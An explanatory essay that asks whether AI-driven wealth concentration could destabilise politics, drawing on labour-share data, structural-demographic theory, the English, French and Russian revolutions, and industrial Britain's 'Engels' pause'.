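# Could AI-driven wealth concentration cause political instability? What the historical record shows

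## How AI could concentrate wealth, and why that might unsettle politics

AI could change who receives a country's income. Most people live on wages, while a much smaller group lives mainly on what it owns. If AI systems take over much of the work people do, money that employers now pay in wages would go to the owners of those systems and of the chips, data centres and companies behind them. Many writers expect this to cause political trouble, up to and including revolution.

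That expectation combines an economic claim, that AI will concentrate wealth, with a historical one, that concentrated wealth unsettles politics. Informed people dispute both. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) described one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and another in which a few firms and their shareholders take most of the gains. He declined to say which was more likely. The dispute over the historical claim is much older. Some very unequal societies fell apart, while others remained stable for generations.

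### Terms

Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes, and income is what it receives in a year. Wealth concentration is the share of total wealth held by the richest few, such as the top 1 percent. Inequality of income or wealth is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 100 (one person has everything). It is the average gap between every possible pair of people, as a percentage of twice the average holding. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, puts the American Gini at 42 for income before redistribution and 75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 63, for South Africa in 2014. South Africa held an ordinary general election that year, and seven years later riots there killed more than 300 people.

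The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. A related measure, the relative wage, is a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. For the average worker, it equals the labour share divided by the fraction of the population that works. So if the labour share falls by a tenth and that fraction stays the same, average pay falls by a tenth relative to GDP per person, even if pay rises after inflation.

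These all measure vertical inequality, which is inequality between individuals or households. AI could also widen horizontal inequality, which is inequality between ethnic, religious or regional groups, if the gains are concentrated in a few cities.

Political instability is a loose term for several kinds of events. Protests and riots are at the mild end. In a coup, soldiers or officials seize the government, while in a revolution a mass movement overthrows it. State breakdown is a government's loss of control through revolution, civil war or collapse. In democratic erosion, which is slower and usually bloodless, an elected leader weakens the courts, the press, the legislature and elections. These events need not share a cause, so evidence that inequality is associated with street protests is not evidence that it is associated with coups.

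### How AI could move income from workers to owners

The worry goes back at least to the economist David Ricardo, who changed his mind and concluded that the machinery of the Industrial Revolution was hurting workers. As the economist Paul Krugman explains, Ricardo saw that a technology which raises demand for capital and lowers demand for labour can push wages down even while GDP rises.

For most of the period since, workers have been protected by the fact that people are needed to put capital to use. Trammell and Patel use the example of hammers, where a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Similarly, as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and each hour of work is worth more. This has tended to limit the concentration of wealth.

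Economists express the strength of this correction as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms shift their mix of capital and labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. In the standard textbook model, the ratio of capital income to labour income varies with capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income therefore falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. For example, if capital receives 40 percent of a country's income and capital per worker doubles, the capital share drops to 25 percent when σ is 0.5 and rises to about 49 percent when σ is 2. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as robust evidence that capital has not been a ready substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

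Advanced AI could push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, above 1. If robots can run and repair other robots, extra capital stays useful without extra workers, however much of it there is, and capital's share of income rises.

A high capital share would widen inequality because people own unequal amounts of capital. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all income came from capital, and all Americans held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise from 42 to about 75, the Gini of wealth. But Americans hold different mixes of assets. Property, typically a home, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Shares in companies would gain far more, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. The Gini for public stock ownership appears to be well over 90. The fastest-growing young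 firms are often private, open only to founders, early staff and large investors, and private firms' part of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

The last step is compounding. Rich investors tend to save more and earn higher returns. A fortune growing at 7 percent a year doubles relative to one growing at 5 percent in about 37 years, and in a fully automated economy, wages would not rise to help people with less wealth catch up.

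Owners can also gain well before machines replace most workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, distinguish two ways innovation affects the distribution of income. First, innovators collect a surplus that generally exceeds the cost of the innovation, because patents and market power keep rivals out. Second, innovations alter the demand for labour, which changes wages and moves income between groups even if total output grows. Barr sees reasons to expect the innovators' surplus to be large in AI, since data and computing power bring economies of scale and the leading firms can use their own models to build the next ones.

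### When the argument fails

The argument fails if people remain necessary. Trammell and Patel accept that if AI greatly raises productivity but some important goods still require human labour, demand for that labour would soar and labour's share of income might rise. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a version of this case. As long as human thinking remains an essential input, inequality rises at first and then falls back towards its earlier level. If AI can do without human thinking, the share of output going to AI may rise sharply before shortages of computing power and robots limit it.

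The sharpest criticism of Trammell and Patel comes from the economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but argues that the labour share would fall to zero only if machines beat people at every task or capital accumulated without limit. Unlimited accumulation requires the return on capital to stay above what savers demand plus depreciation forever. Fast progress makes that harder, because next year's chips make this year's nearly worthless and investors want compensation for the loss. Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel skip the obvious possibility that the capital share settles at 50, 60 or 70 percent.

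This is a good objection to the essay's endpoint, but it is much less reassuring about politics. A capital share of 70 percent leaves workers 30 percent of national income, far less than at any time in the modern American record.

Competition could also keep AI from concentrating wealth, because if many firms sell equally good AI, prices fall towards cost and customers benefit. Government policy could too. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model of machines that perfectly replace workers, the long-run gains all flow to whatever cannot be reproduced, such as land. The state can tax those gains and compensate workers without harming the economy, since nobody can make less land to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel answer that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, too little for a tax on them to eliminate inequality. They want a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between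 countries so that owners cannot avoid it by moving their investments. Albrecht replies that while firms still need workers, such a tax hurts workers, because owners invest less and people with fewer tools earn less.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation in the United States would lower labour's share and raise average wages, though wages in some sectors could drop and wealth would become more unequal. This makes revolt harder to predict, because it is unclear whether people react to their pay or to labour's share.

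Politics is outside the scope of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper, but they conclude that the losers from technological progress will rationally oppose it where compensating them costs too much.

### What the figures show in late 2026

The official US labour share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (chart accompanying Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). If the drop since 2000 held across the whole economy, and the same fraction of people were in work, average pay would have fallen about 17 percent relative to output per person. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of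 gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. This year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI has probably contributed little to the fall in labour's share of income so far. That share had already dropped to about 54 to 57 percent in the years after 2010. In a November speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr said that the decline began in 2001 and had been particularly steep over the past year. He attributed part of it to changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital, and listed three possible causes for the rest: labour-saving technology, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining by workers. The economist Matthew Rognlie,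 whose work *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites, traced much of the earlier rise in capital's share to housing and price mark-ups. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread loss of jobs to AI by August 2026, but they found a growing employment gap for young workers.

The top 1 percent of U.S. households also held a record share of wealth in the second quarter of 2026, at 32.5 percent, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), which uses Federal Reserve quarterly data going back to 1989. The next 9 percent held 36.4 percent and the bottom half 2.3 percent. The bottom half had 3.5 percent in 1989 and under 1 percent after the housing crash, so its share today is low but not the lowest on record. The top 1 percent own about 51 percent of stocks and funds, so a stock market boom, whatever its cause, raises their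 share of wealth fastest. Barr roughly estimates that the 400 richest Americans hold 4 percent of national wealth, up from 3 percent in 2022.

The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), a survey of households, shows that income inequality, by contrast, fell slightly over those three years. Median real family income grew by 7 percent, while mean real family income fell by 6 percent.

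Experts are uneasy and divided. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, professional-grade forecasters and the public, which closed in February 2026. Most experts foresaw large advances in AI without an economic transformation in the near term. Five months later, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Its initial signatories were more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement, as quoted by AP, warns of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" over a vastly shorter time, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. Within two days it had close to 2,000 signatories, and Axios' *Top economists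 issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) counted prominent figures of both left and right among them. The signatories called for preparation, but the organisers did not present concentrated wealth as a settled outcome, and Agrawal said expressly that it was not predetermined.

### Four accounts of how inequality leads to instability

Scholars of revolutions and coups have offered at least four accounts of what happens when wealth becomes concentrated in a few hands, as it might with AI, and they disagree about who starts the conflict.

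The most familiar explanation is popular grievance. People who get less than they think they deserve grow angry, and enough angry people will riot or rebel. Whether AI makes them angry depends on what they compare themselves with. If they respond to absolute hardship, an AI economy with cheap goods and rising wages might stay calm. If they compare themselves with the owners, a falling relative wage is enough to anger them, and we should expect unrest among displaced workers, worst where the losses come fast. The weakness of this explanation is that anger is common but revolt is rare. Angry workers have traditionally gone on strike, but strikes also lose their force against an employer who no longer needs workers.

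In the second account, the danger comes from elites. Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory combines popular hardship, elite rivalry and state weakness in a single index of political stress. It gives a large role to elite overproduction, which means more people seeking high positions than there are positions to fill. Those who miss out have money, education and contacts, and they can turn other people's grievances into a movement. AI could worsen elite overproduction by blocking professional careers, or by creating many new fortunes whose owners all want influence over a fixed number of offices. If it creates only a few fortunes, though, competition among the rich might shrink.

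In the third account, the rich break the rules out of fear. The wider the gap in a democracy, the more a poor majority stands to gain from taxing the wealthy, and the more reason the wealthy have to prevent it. They may back a coup, or a leader who will undermine elections. If AI widens the gap, this account implies that democracy could erode without mass unrest. It also implies that owners who can easily move their assets abroad have less to fear from taxation and less reason to attack democracy. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile.

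The fourth account holds that angry people and ambitious rivals exist nearly everywhere, and that governments fall when they can no longer pay their soldiers or relieve distress. Governments tax income from capital at lower rates than income from work. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, revenue will therefore fall relative to the economy unless tax rates change, possibly when displaced workers need the most help. A government that managed to tax the owners could be richer than any before it and, on this account, also safer, even with the inequality still in place.

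Political rights could also disappear without any upheaval, a more troubling possibility that none of the four covers well. Trammell and Patel discuss an argument they associate with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to masses of workers who could organise. If workers lost that power, they could lose their political rights too. A ruling group with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without anyone else's support. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think ordinary people could keep a say through their capacity to disrupt, even if they were no longer needed for production, and that redistribution gets easier once nobody has to be rewarded for hard work.

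### Reading the historical record

Using history to choose between these accounts can mislead if we study only the societies that broke down, an error called selection on the outcome. Suppose there are a hundred kingdoms, eighty of them very unequal, and one in ten of each kind collapses. A historian who studies only the ten collapses finds that eight involved great inequality and concludes that inequality was to blame, even though the equal kingdoms were just as likely to collapse. The error is especially easy to make with wealth. Trammell and Patel, following the economist Thomas Piketty, point out that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record. Historians will therefore find concentrated wealth in every society that had a revolution, including those that had long been at peace, and in every society that stayed peaceful.

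To judge whether inequality caused an upheaval, researchers can compare the society with others that were just as unequal but held together, or with itself in calmer decades. A natural experiment, in which a past event hit some places harder than others for reasons unrelated to their politics, is better still. Natural experiments are scarce, and there are hardly any for the great revolutions.

The timing of political crises is also hard to predict. Historians distinguish slow pressures, such as decades of falling relative wages or mounting public debt, from triggers, such as a failed harvest, a lost war or a new tax. A trigger causes only brief disruption when there is little pressure, and a country under pressure can look stable for years if no trigger comes. A quiet decade therefore doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, and predictions of exactly when a revolution will happen deserve suspicion.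 But someone who believes that pressures lead to crises can always blame a failed prediction on a missing trigger. Testing this theory requires a prediction of how much more often crises should happen when pressure is high, and over what period.

AI could act in both ways. A labour share that falls by about a point a year is a pressure, while mass layoffs within a few months would be closer to a trigger. Korinek worries about speed. When the July statement came out, he said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

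## England in 1642, France in 1789 and Russia in 1917

Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist, developed the structural-demographic theory from a single case, the English Civil War. King Charles I and Parliament went to war in 1642, Parliament's army won, and in 1649 the victors beheaded the king and abolished the monarchy. Goldstone studied slow changes in population, prices, wages, tax receipts and the size of the upper class to explain how a government with an established church, courts and a long internal peace could lose control so completely. He then applied the same method to France before 1789. His original cases did not include Russia, where the tsar fell in March 1917 and the Bolsheviks seized power that November, but many people regard it as the textbook revolution against inequality.

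### From population growth to civil war

England's population grew from just over 2 million around 1520 to more than 5 million in 1640. *East and West in the Seventeenth Century* (Goldstone, 1988) attributes the growth mainly to fewer deaths from infectious disease. Farm output did not keep up. According to *Early Modern England*, a chapter by Peter Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov, the price of grain rose almost eightfold between 1500 and 1640, while the price of manufactured goods only tripled.

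Historians used to blame this inflation on silver shipped from Spain's American mines. Goldstone disputes this using the equation MV = PQ, where the stock of money times the speed at which it changes hands equals the price level times the quantity of goods sold. English prices rose by several hundred percent, but the silver in circulation grew by only about 33 percent in the sixteenth century. He thinks the missing factor was V. People without land moved into towns and crafts and had to buy food that their grandparents had grown for themselves, so each coin changed hands more often. After 1650, silver shipments were larger than ever, but population had stopped growing and prices were flat. A regression in his later book predicts prices from population, harvest quality and time, and accounts for 99 percent of the variation. The comparison with the years after 1650 is better evidence than this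 close fit, because two series that both climb for over a century will fit each other closely whether or not one causes the other.

Wages rose much more slowly than food prices. Turchin and Nefedov estimate that real wages fell by more than 40 percent between 1500 and 1640. Rents rose by about 600 percent over the last century of that period. The share of labourers with no land beyond a cottage and its garden rose from 11 percent before 1560 to 40 percent after 1620. Income was moving from people who worked the land to people who owned it, the nearest English equivalent of a falling labour share.

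The Crown could not tax those rising rents effectively. Its main land tax, the subsidy, was meant to take a proportion of each landowner's wealth, but landowners assessed one another as unpaid local magistrates, and the values they declared hardly changed. Assessments may have been 80 percent of an estate's market value in the 1540s, but late in the century they were often 3 percent or less. Sir Walter Raleigh thought the entries were "not the hundreth part of our wealth". By 1628 a subsidy was worth a sixth of what it had been in the mid-sixteenth century. The Crown sold land to make up the shortfall. It owned 25 to 30 percent of England after it seized the monasteries in the 1530s, but only 5 to 10 percent by 1600. After that it borrowed, sold titles and monopolies, and turned Ship Money, an old wartime levy on port towns, into a yearly tax on the whole country. By the late 1630s half of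 its ordinary revenue was already pledged to its creditors.

High taxes did not cause England's breakdown in 1642. Turchin and Nefedov estimate that real revenue per head on the eve of the Civil War was half its level in the late fifteenth century. Goldstone concludes that taxes were too low overall, that the rich evaded them, and that the emergency levies fell hardest on the poor and annoyed nearly everyone else.

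Meanwhile the upper class had grown faster than the population, as more younger sons survived to adulthood and newcomers who had profited from rising prices bought Crown land. The number of households claiming gentry status tripled between 1540 and 1640, while the population roughly doubled. Shropshire had 48 gentry families in 1423 and 470 in 1623. Enrolments at Oxford and Cambridge rose fivefold from the early sixteenth century, partly because a degree might lead to a post in the Church or the administration, but the number of posts did not grow as fast. Individual members of the class were also getting poorer. An esquire, the rank below a knight, had an income worth 130 to 210 quarters of wheat in 1524 and only 45 to 130 in 1640. Five quarters would feed a family for a year, so esquires were in no danger of hunger, but they were losing their position. In county after county they fought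 over seats in Parliament and places on the magistrates' bench.

The trigger was a Scottish revolt in 1637 against Charles's attempt to impose the English prayer book on Scotland's Presbyterian church. Earlier monarchs had survived Scottish wars, but Charles had no credit left, and he governed through a gentry that could not agree on how to deal with the emergency. Crowds of apprentices filled the streets of London, and in 1641 artisans and merchants took over the city's government. Peasant revolts played only a small part. The two sides in the war came from the same regions, the same classes and sometimes the same families, which is hard to reconcile with a simple war of poor against rich.

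Revisionist historians instead blame the civil war on Charles's incompetence and on factions at court. Goldstone replies that no seventeenth-century king could avoid war forever, and that any war would have bankrupted Charles. Nobody can test that claim, but there is very good evidence that the Crown was close to bankruptcy before the Scots rebelled.

### The political stress indicator

For his doctoral thesis, Goldstone reduced this account to a single number for each decade, the political stress indicator (PSI). He explains the method in *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017), a memoir of the theory's first 25 years. The PSI is the product of three components. The popular component, which he called mass mobilisation potential, combined real wages, the growth of towns and the share of young people in the population. Low pay gave people a reason to protest, towns made it easier for them to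 gather, and the young were readier to take up new ideas. The second component measured competition within the elite, using figures for social mobility and university enrolment, and the third measured the state's financial distress.

He multiplied the components because he had noticed that a strike, a coup or a peasant rising sets one group against one opponent, while in a revolution elites fight the state and each other, workers fight employers, and peasants fight landlords. If each component stands at 1 in a calm decade, the product rises to 8 when all three double but only to 2 when the popular component alone doubles. Adding the components would give a rise from 3 to 6 in the first case and from 3 to 4 in the second, so a country with a single serious problem would seem much closer to revolution than it does when they are multiplied.

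In the 2017 memoir, the PSI for England is low and stable before the seventeenth century, rises sharply to a peak in 1640–1660, and then declines. Goldstone's 1993 letter in The New York Review of Books instead puts the peak in the 1630s, with stress staying high through the 1640s, easing in the 1650s, rising again in the 1660s and reaching a minimal level by the 1680s. People could have used an index that peaked before the war as a warning, but a peak during the war may partly reflect the war itself, since fighting ruins a government's finances and disrupts trade.

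The historian Lawrence Stone, whose own work on the gentry had supplied some of the evidence, was unpersuaded. In his reply to that letter, he complained that readers still did not know how much weight each factor carried, or why, and he called the indicator a "pseudo-scientific methodology". His complaint about weights is sound. Goldstone's formula multiplies its components together, so multiplying one of them by a constant only rescales the whole curve. To give a component more weight, you have to raise it to a power. Squaring elite competition, for example, would change the curve's shape. Goldstone uses a power of 1 throughout, which Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, call a good starting place where no fundamental theory exists, but not the only choice. Historians mostly rejected Goldstone's book, but the American Sociological Association gave it its top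 award.

The index also fits some of the evidence poorly. The English overthrew a second king, James II, in 1688–89, when by Goldstone's own account stress was relatively low. He argues that low stress kept the change of ruler small and allowed it to produce lasting constitutional liberties instead of a dictatorship. That may well be right, but if so, the PSI indicates how badly a crisis will go more than whether a government will fall. *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles* (Alexander, 2016) tested several models descended from the theory on English data from the Middle Ages onward. The simplest one tracked population well, but Alexander found that large-scale unrest mainly followed a much shorter cycle of one or two generations.

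Goldstone studied calm periods as well as breakdowns. He reports that population had grown substantially in the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion he examined between 1500 and 1900, and that it hardly grew in roughly 1450–1550 and 1660–1760, when Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China had few such upheavals. In the two Asian empires he found the same sequence as in England. The founder of China's Ming dynasty had his land-tax quotas carved on stone tablets in 1385, and the tax stayed the same while population more than doubled. When the dynasty fell in 1644, soldiers it could no longer pay were at the core of the revolt. Comparing calm and violent periods strengthens his case, but the comparison covers only two long quiet spells and a few waves of upheaval, and Britain's population grew very fast after 1760 without a revolution.

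### The same method applied to France

Goldstone extended the PSI to France in his 1991 book, *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, and reports that it matched the timing of the revolutions of 1789, 1830 and 1848. His argument closely resembles the one for England. France's population grew from a little over 20 million early in the eighteenth century to about 28 million by 1789. The economic historian Ernest Labrousse estimated that prices rose by more than 60 percent between the 1730s and the 1780s, while wages rose by only about 25 percent. Trade and manufacturing grew faster than farming, but the Crown's taxes fell mostly on farming, and nobles and clergy escaped much of the burden. Rich commoners competed for offices that conferred noble rank. By 1788, after France had borrowed heavily to help the American colonists against Britain, interest and repayments made up about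 half of royal spending.

Two short-term shocks followed in 1788. The Crown ran out of lenders that summer, which forced Louis XVI to call the Estates-General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. A bad harvest the same year drove the price of bread to a peak in July 1789.

Several other explanations fit the same events. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that military competition between states pushed monarchies into conflict with their own elites, and France's war debts fit her theory at least as well as Goldstone's. She also objected that people are not passive animals who rebel when population pressure rises. The leading historians of the French Revolution at the time looked for its causes in political culture, meaning new ideas about what made a government legitimate. The French result is also a weaker test than the English one. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) acknowledge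 in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* that the general theory needs a specific model for each country. A researcher who already knows when the revolution happened could unintentionally choose measures that peak at the right moment.

### Were these countries unusually unequal?

The PSI contains no direct measure of inequality, so Goldstone's work does not settle whether countries that had revolutions were more unequal than others.

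The standard estimate for France comes from *The Income Inequality of France in Historical Perspective* (2000), by the economists Christian Morrisson and Wayne Snyder. They divided the population into a handful of classes, such as nobles and clergy, large farmers, and day labourers, and estimated an average income for each. By their figures, the richest tenth received about half of all income and the income Gini was between 55 and 60, far above the American figure of 42 and a little below South Africa's record of 63.

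But a Gini of 56 means something different in a poor country. If a country produces little more than its people need to survive, the rich cannot take much, so inequality cannot go very high. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011), by the economists Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, calculates how high the Gini could go if a tiny elite took everything above bare subsistence. Its "extraction ratio" is the actual Gini as a percentage of that maximum.

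They put subsistence at 300 dollars a year, in 1990 prices, and average income in France in 1788 at 1,135 dollars. If almost everyone lived on 300 dollars, the elite would receive the other 835 out of every 1,135, or 74 percent of all income. When the elite is very small, the Gini is practically equal to that share, so the highest possible Gini was about 74. The actual Gini was about 56, or 76 percent of that maximum, which means the French rich were taking about three-quarters of the most they could have taken without starving people.

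The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The 1688 row uses the first good table of English incomes, and nothing as reliable exists for 1642. The Russian row assumes an average income of about four times subsistence, in line with the usual estimates of Russian GDP. The last row is the hypothetical in which all American income comes from capital and everyone holds the same mix of assets.

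| Society | Income Gini | Average income ÷ subsistence | Highest possible Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1688 | 45 | 4.7 | 79 | 57% |
| France, 1788 | 56 | 3.8 | 74 | 76% |
| Russia, 1904 | 36 | about 4 | about 75 | about 48% |
| United States, recent | 42 | over 100 | 99 | 42% |
| United States, all income from capital | 75 | over 100 | 99 | 76% |

France's extraction ratio was high but typical of poor agrarian societies. The average among the 28 that Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson studied was also about three-quarters. These estimates are rough, and a few colonial societies came out above 100 percent, which cannot be right. Still, nothing in them suggests that France was more likely than the others to have a revolution.

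Russia is an even worse fit for the idea that great inequality causes revolution. *Russian Inequality on the Eve of Revolution* (Nafziger and Lindert, 2012) estimates incomes by social class in each of the 50 provinces of European Russia for 1904, the year before the country's first revolution. It puts the Gini at about 36, which was middling for the time and lower than in China, the United States or Russia in the early twenty-first century. An earlier estimate by the economist Paul Gregory, cited in *Social Tension in the Provinces of the Russian Empire* (Popov, Konchakov and Didenko), gives the top 1 percent of earners about 15 percent of national income. It is also unclear whether inequality was rising. Estimates for Moscow province in 1811, when most Russian peasants were still serfs, put the Gini at 57 to 65, but the province had many great nobles and was not typical. Other work finds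 that Russian inequality was roughly flat from 1820 to 1920.

Defeat by Japan set off the Russian revolution of 1905, but most of the army stayed loyal and the tsar kept his throne. By 1917 the distribution of income had probably not changed much, but Russia was losing a far larger war, Petrograd was short of bread, and the city's garrison went over to the crowds. Historians of Russia have long debated whether revolution grew out of a flawed rural economy, with great estates next to tiny peasant plots, or out of war and political blunders in a country that was otherwise developing well. The income figures are evidence against the simplest version of the first view. They do not refute it altogether, because peasants may resent a landlord's ownership of the fields far more than a national Gini coefficient would suggest.

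### A hundred past crises and the 75 percent figure

Turchin and his colleagues are trying to base the theory on many more cases by compiling CrisisDB, a database of societies that went into crisis, from ancient times to the modern era. In his book *End Times* (2023), he drew on roughly a hundred of these cases and reported that about 75 percent ended in revolution, civil war or both.

The 75 percent is the chance of revolution or civil war for a society already in crisis, not for very unequal societies in general. CrisisDB covers only periods when a society entered a crisis, so it leaves out unequal countries where nothing much went wrong. To get the risk for an unequal society picked at random, one would also need to know how often such societies enter a crisis, which can't be estimated from CrisisDB. The risk of revolution or civil war by that route would be 7.5 percent if one in ten enters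 a crisis within fifty years, and 37.5 percent if half do.

The 75 percent figure may be too high even for societies in crisis. Historians write more about disasters than about recoveries, and a dangerous decade that ended in a sensible reform may not look like a crisis in hindsight. Turchin's colleagues have started looking for such cases. The *Structural-Demographic Theory* page on his website lists a 2025 paper on four crises that reform defused, in early republican Rome, in England and Russia in the mid-nineteenth century, and in the United States. The Russian state freed its serfs in 1861 and avoided a crisis, but it fell in 1917.

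Critics also say that checking a theory about past revolutions against more past revolutions is not a real test. Turchin replies that it is, as long as nobody used the new cases to build the theory. He calls this retrodiction. For example, a theory that Goldstone developed from England implies that certain trends will appear in some ancient empire, and a researcher who then collects the data may find that they don't. Turchin and the historian Daniel Hoyer say that studies of this kind have already worked for about 20 past societies, and they expect the theory to fail for some others and to need revision.

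He is right about the logic. Geologists and astronomers routinely test theories on past events, and this is valid if the data were new to the people who built the theory. But if the 20 societies are already famous for their upheavals, the test has the same selection problem. A useful test would draw societies at random, have one group calculate the PSI for each decade without knowing the politics, and then compare the results with what happened.

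### Violence as a cause of equality

Inequality may cause violence, but the historian Walter Scheidel is more interested in how violence reduces inequality. *The Great Leveler* (2017) surveys the evidence from prehistory to the present and argues that only very violent shocks have ever reduced inequality by a lot: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that remake society, the collapse of states, and epidemics on the scale of the Black Death. In Japan the top 1 percent's share of income dropped from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945. In Russia the Gini index fell from 36 in 1904 to about 23 by the late 1960s, after the Bolsheviks had confiscated land, factories and much else, at the cost of millions of lives. The French Revolution reduced income inequality far less. Other scholars give more credit to progressive taxes, schools and trade unions, and Scheidel answers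 that the world wars made many of those reforms possible.

Scheidel does not claim that inequality caused the shocks, and it certainly did not cause the Black Death. But if he is even partly right that violence destroys fortunes and peace lets them grow, countries with a long history of peace will tend to be more unequal than countries that have recently had a revolution. Comparing countries at a single date could then make inequality look harmless, or even good for stability, when it is neither. A fair test has to measure inequality before the upheaval, as Nafziger and Lindert did for 1904.

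### What carries over to AI

Much of Goldstone's mechanism does not apply to AI. In all of his agrarian cases, the first cause was a population growing faster than its food supply, which strained wages, public finances and elite careers at the same time. Rich countries today have slow-growing or shrinking populations and plenty of food, and cheap AI would, if anything, lower prices. Modern governments also do not lose most of their tax revenue to inflation because landowners refuse to update a tax register. The English pressures built up over more than a century, while AI's effects may arrive within a decade or two.

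We also cannot tell from the English and French cases whether people react to their real wages or their relative wages. Goldstone used real wages, and Turchin later switched to relative wages. In England both fell, so either version of the index would have risen before 1642. If AI raised real wages but lowered relative wages, Goldstone's measure would show popular pressure falling, while Turchin's would show it rising.

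The closest parallel is in public finance. England's income shifted towards rent, but its tax system went on collecting from everything else. A shift of income from wages to more lightly taxed capital would expose the same weakness. The English gentry could escape the Crown's taxes simply by continuing to report old figures for their income, and Parliament, where they sat, had little reason to stop them. Owners of AI companies who can influence tax law or move their assets abroad might avoid taxes as easily. But this is a policy problem, and governments now know far more about their citizens' incomes than Charles I did.

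The evidence on elites is harder to apply to AI, because England's upper class grew crowded, whereas AI may create only a few great fortunes. Graduates whose careers AI had blocked would be a closer match, since Oxford and Cambridge trained young men for posts that did not exist.

The PSI multiplies its components, so AI's effect on it depends largely on whether AI would raise all of them together, as population growth did. If AI doubled the popular component by holding wages down, but the government halved its financial distress by taxing the owners, the PSI would not change. If the government failed to tax them and the number of frustrated graduates also doubled, the PSI would at least quadruple, and it would rise eightfold if financial distress doubled too.

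The extraction ratio alone should not cause alarm either. The hypothetical United States in the last row of the table has the same ratio as France in 1788, 76 percent, but it could feed and house its poorest citizens many times over. Like old-regime France, though, it would have a population that owned little and depended on the decisions of those who owned a great deal.

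## Britain from the Luddites to 1914

Industrial Britain is the closest precedent for technology raising the returns to capital. Between the late eighteenth century and the 1850s, the rate of profit rose substantially, while real wages rose little for much of that time. Just before the First World War, British wealth was far more concentrated than American wealth is today. Workers broke machines and burned barns, and millions signed petitions, but Britain had no revolution.

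### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after him and estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 percent. The real wage therefore fell by about 23 percent relative to output per worker. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent, which reversed more than half of that fall.

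Allen explains both phases with one model of economic growth. New inventions raised the demand for scarce capital, so its return climbed from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the 1850s. In his model only property owners save, and they invest their high profits in more factories, machines and railways. By about the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages then rose in line with output.

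That recovery depended on capital needing workers, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was below 1. If AI pushed it above 1, the first phase of Allen's account could happen without the second.

Allen's figures are disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated them with newer estimates of GDP. He found that output per worker rose by 43.9 percent between 1770 and 1840, while real wages rose by 27.1 percent. That gap is much smaller than Allen's.

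Crafts also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share of national income. On his account, the calculation should use the prices of everything the country produced, including exported cotton cloth, rather than the prices of what workers bought, such as bread, rent and clothes. Cloth prices were falling very fast, so a cloth employer was paying more in real terms for each worker, even if the worker could not buy much more food. Measured against the prices of British output, wages rose by 39.8 percent between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker. The table compares the resulting shares of national income, in percent.

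| Year | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Crafts | Capital share, Allen | Capital share, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 28.3 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 31.3 |

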